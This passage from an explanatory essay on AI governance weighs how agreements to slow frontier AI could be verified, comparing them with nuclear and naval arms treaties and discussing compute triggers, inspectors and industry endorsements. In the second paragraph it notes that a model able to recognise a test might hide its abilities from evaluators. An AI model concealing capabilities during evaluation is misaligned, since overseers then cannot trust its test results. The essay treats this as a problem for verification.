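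The most accurate triggers require the inspections that are most dangerous to let a rival carry out. This helps explain why the treaty drafters base their triggers on compute, a poor proxy for capability that outsiders can check from a distance, while the American proposals base theirs on capability itself. A company can safely show a domestic evaluator more, because the evaluator does not work for a military rival.

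Drafters can try to lower *a* or raise *s*. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on chips could show what kind of work the chips are doing, which would reduce the need for on-site inspectors. A neutral body could also test a model and tell other governments only whether it had crossed the threshold. But those governments would have to trust the testers, and a model that can recognise a test might hide its abilities. Amodei calls evaluators inside companies the key to verifying any promise to slow down. That may work between American companies, but China would have little reason to accept an American evaluator's word. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China each run their own checks, but admit that the checks could leak sensitive information.

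### How far does the comparison with arms control go?

Anthropic has cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for slowing or pausing AI, according to Scientific American. Under the main one, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could count the missiles, watch their destruction and stand guard at a factory gate. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of building a missile within the banned range. Defining the limit in kilometres did not prevent that dispute, and "significantly greater capabilities" will be harder to define.

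The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. A government that gives up a type of missile loses one military option, while a government that holds back AI may also delay medicines and economic growth. This difference weakens the case for an indefinite ban more than the case for a short wait, which would only postpone those benefits.

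Another serious difference is speed. The three months of consultation under the 1936 naval treaty were short compared with the years it took to build a battleship. The leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a consultation that long could outlast the lead it was meant to protect.

Copying makes limits harder to keep, since a stolen or published model can spread without a factory. But it also gives the leader unusual influence over its followers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones and can steal American methods. If American companies slowed down, others would have less to copy, whereas one navy's restraint did not slow another's shipbuilding in any comparable way.

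A national law that binds private AI companies could hold where a treaty between states might not. Governments cannot compel one another to obey a treaty, but they can inspect, fine or close a company within their borders. However, a government might not want to use such a law. American officials loosened the limits on chip sales to China while taking a share of the revenue, and they may also be reluctant to restrict AI companies that they regard as a national advantage.

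Two other features of AI favour control. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count physical hardware, and only a handful of companies can afford the largest runs. The United States may also have time to spare. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the country's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a research lead of a few months. If American companies moved two-thirds of their computing power to other uses, they would still have three times as much for research as China has in total. The argument would weaken if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies could not.

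Many people in the industry also say they want common rules. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, recalls that Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed Amodei's September plan within hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented, and Washington called the plan a hoax.

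Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine. The companies' endorsements also require little of them while nobody knows what pacing would involve, as Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Publishing a numerical threshold, and naming an outsider who can declare that a model has reached it, would give the companies something definite to accept or refuse.
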